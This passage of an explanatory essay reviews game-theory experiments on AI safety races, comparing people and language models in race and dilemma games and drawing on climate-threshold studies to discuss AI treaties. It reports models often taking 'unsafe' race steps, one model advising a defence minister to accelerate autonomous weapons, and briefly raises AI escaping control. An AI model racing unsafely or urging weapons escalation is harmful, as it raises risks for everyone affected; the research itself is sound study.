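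People behaved alike in the 60% and 90% conditions, even though these two trust games require very different amounts of trust. A player at 60% should be safe only if it thinks its rival is more than 68% likely to be safe too, given the payoffs in the table. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough. A player at 90% gives up only 1.4 units by being safe even if its rival is certain to be unsafe. People nevertheless took unsafe steps more than half the time. They may have misjudged the odds or simply wanted to win, but their choices don't show which.

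The equilibria change again if players can respond to each other. Always playing safe is then never an equilibrium, because a rival can take one unsafe step, copy the other player from then on, and win by half a step at little risk. At 90%, only one of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han compare is an equilibrium, which is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this strategy leaves a player half a step behind. That is an advantage in this game because only winners can suffer a setback, whereas a catastrophe in a real AI race would harm the loser too.

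### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play this race. It first tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and its expected payoff 17% of the time. Its share of unsafe steps ranged from zero to about a third when the story changed but the rules stayed the same. A model can therefore give valid-looking answers without keeping track of the race.

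The audit did not cover the seven models compared with people. Those models may have calculated their payoffs or reacted to the word "unsafe". The next table shows how often five of them took unsafe steps. Its first row gives the prediction of an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
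| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor these five models switched as sharply as the theory predicts. Claude Opus 5 did, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

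GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move was a much weaker predictor of its next step. In a statistical model that Pham and colleagues trained to make these predictions, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. People's races also varied more, covering all 11 patterns the researchers identified, while Claude Opus 5's races covered two. A simulation that uses copies of one model to represent many governments would leave out most of that variety.

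A language model's prompt can affect its choices more than the game does. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to how often they took unsafe steps.

Only two models played in groups of more than two. With three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano took unsafe steps 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with group size, but the researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and no matching two-player races.

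The payoffs also change with the number of rivals, however. The players share a benefit of 4 per round whatever the size of the group, and each safe player pays 1 for precautions. If all are safe, each therefore earns 1 per round in a pair, 0.33 in a group of three, nothing in a group of four, and −0.2 in a group of five. Each player's average share of the prize also falls, from 50 in a pair to 20 in a group of five.

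These changes alone make safety harder to sustain. If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, universal safety is an equilibrium only when the maximum risk is above 51.5% for two players, 69% for three and 83% for five. At a maximum of 60%, it is an equilibrium for two players but not for three. To keep each player's share of the benefit constant, the total would have to rise from 4 for two players to 10 for five. Each player's share of the prize would still shrink, so the results can't isolate the effect of adding one rival.

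### One-off choices with high stakes

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios, each based on one of six simple games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. The same model usually plays both sides, and its score is how often it reaches the outcome with the highest combined payoff. Scores averaged 61% and varied widely between games and models.

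| Game | Average score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Trust game | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |

In theory, restraint should be rare in a one-off prisoner's dilemma and easier in a trust game. Gemini 3 Flash fits this prediction, with restraint rates of 18% in the prisoner's dilemma and 85% in the trust game. Claude 4.5 Opus shows more restraint in the prisoner's dilemma (98%) than in the trust game (70%). So a model that gives up an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma may still fail to trust a rival that has good reason to cooperate. Most of the 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

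Restraint also depended on how the researchers presented the game. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, the average score in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When they gave the models only the payoffs, the models chose mutual racing, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, 91% of the time.

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether institutions would help. A trusted mediator that privately recommends an action to each side raised the average score of six models by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only three points. In chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages, because models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on, which is the best response in that game. But the models only read about these institutions in the prompt, and did not have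 to negotiate or enforce an agreement.

### Groups facing a shared catastrophe

In the race experiments, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) studied a loss that everyone would share. The 400 participants, all German students, played in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Members first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both nonbinding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

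When the students knew the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay somewhere between 100 and 200, every group failed, and the average group bought 77 chips instead of 151. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, since all ten groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was known and the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine members buy 15 chips each, the last member can avoid a €15 loss by buying 15 chips for €6. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Including the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, although the group as a whole gains €2. This much uncertainty about the threshold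 therefore turns a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. By the same reasoning, it is worth buying the expensive chips as long as the others do too, if the range is no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with data from 500 students, again in groups of ten. (The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers apparently share those groups.)

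| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range increased from 10 to 20, as the theory predicts. In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

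A single decision-maker would respond to uncertainty in the opposite way, by being more careful. If one person chose for all ten students without knowing the threshold, the best choice would be to buy 200 chips to be safe. Similarly, in the earlier sabotage example, a leader that did not know which step would trigger an attack stopped sooner. A single decision-maker is more careful because it bears the whole loss, whereas each member of a group ignores most of the harm they might cause.

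When a group is unsure how much it must contribute, a warning that narrows the uncertainty partway through can increase contributions. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, nine out of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three out of ten contributed at least $120. This rose to four out of ten when a warning halfway through narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, and to seven out of ten when the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132.

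With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Average contributions over the whole game were $124 with the narrower warning and $101 with none, and the difference in the five rounds after the warning was statistically significant. Only two of the groups that received the narrower warning gave the $132 needed to be completely safe. Even without a warning, groups gave far more than the equilibrium contribution of roughly $11, despite repeated play.

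Nobody knows at what level of capability an AI system would escape control. If governments behaved like these groups, a shared fear of reaching that level would lead them to announce ambitious targets and then miss them. Research that located the danger more precisely could help, but perhaps only if it narrowed the range a great deal. A treaty can set its own clear limit, such as a cap on training runs, but breaking that limit wouldn't itself cause a disaster, so members would need another reason to obey it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions against countries that stay out, a remedy also found in coalition theory.

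AI could also be harder than the chip game, where only the group's total mattered, if the danger depends on the least careful developer.

### From players to governments

These experiments test whether an incentive has its predicted effect on people who know their payoffs. The sharp change near a range of 15.8 chips is useful evidence that it does, because the researchers derived the number before running the test. The percentages can't be applied to governments. A student with €15 at stake or an online participant racing for £2 decides alone in minutes, and has no army, voters or intelligence service. Officials can consult experts and take months to decide, but they also disagree with one another and may answer to companies that profit from racing.

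The rules left out much of what an AI agreement would involve. Racers saw their rival's moves after every round, so they could not cheat in secret. They could not talk, inspect each other or sign anything. Members of the chip groups could make promises but could not punish anyone for breaking them.

Language models are worse stand-ins for governments than people are, because changes in wording alter their choices so much. Their answers matter more directly if officials ask them for advice. In the autonomous weapons scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast would have advised a defence minister to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 would have recommended limits.

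Expert simulations include more political detail. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, participants explore how AI might develop and what could go wrong. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, draws its lessons from structured questioning of the game's three senior facilitators. Participants in such a game can make moves that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" excludes. But the paper's lessons rest on the judgement of three people who ran the game. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may affect how participants play. Without a comparison group playing under different rules, facilitators can describe how a race began but can't establish which agreement would have prevented it.
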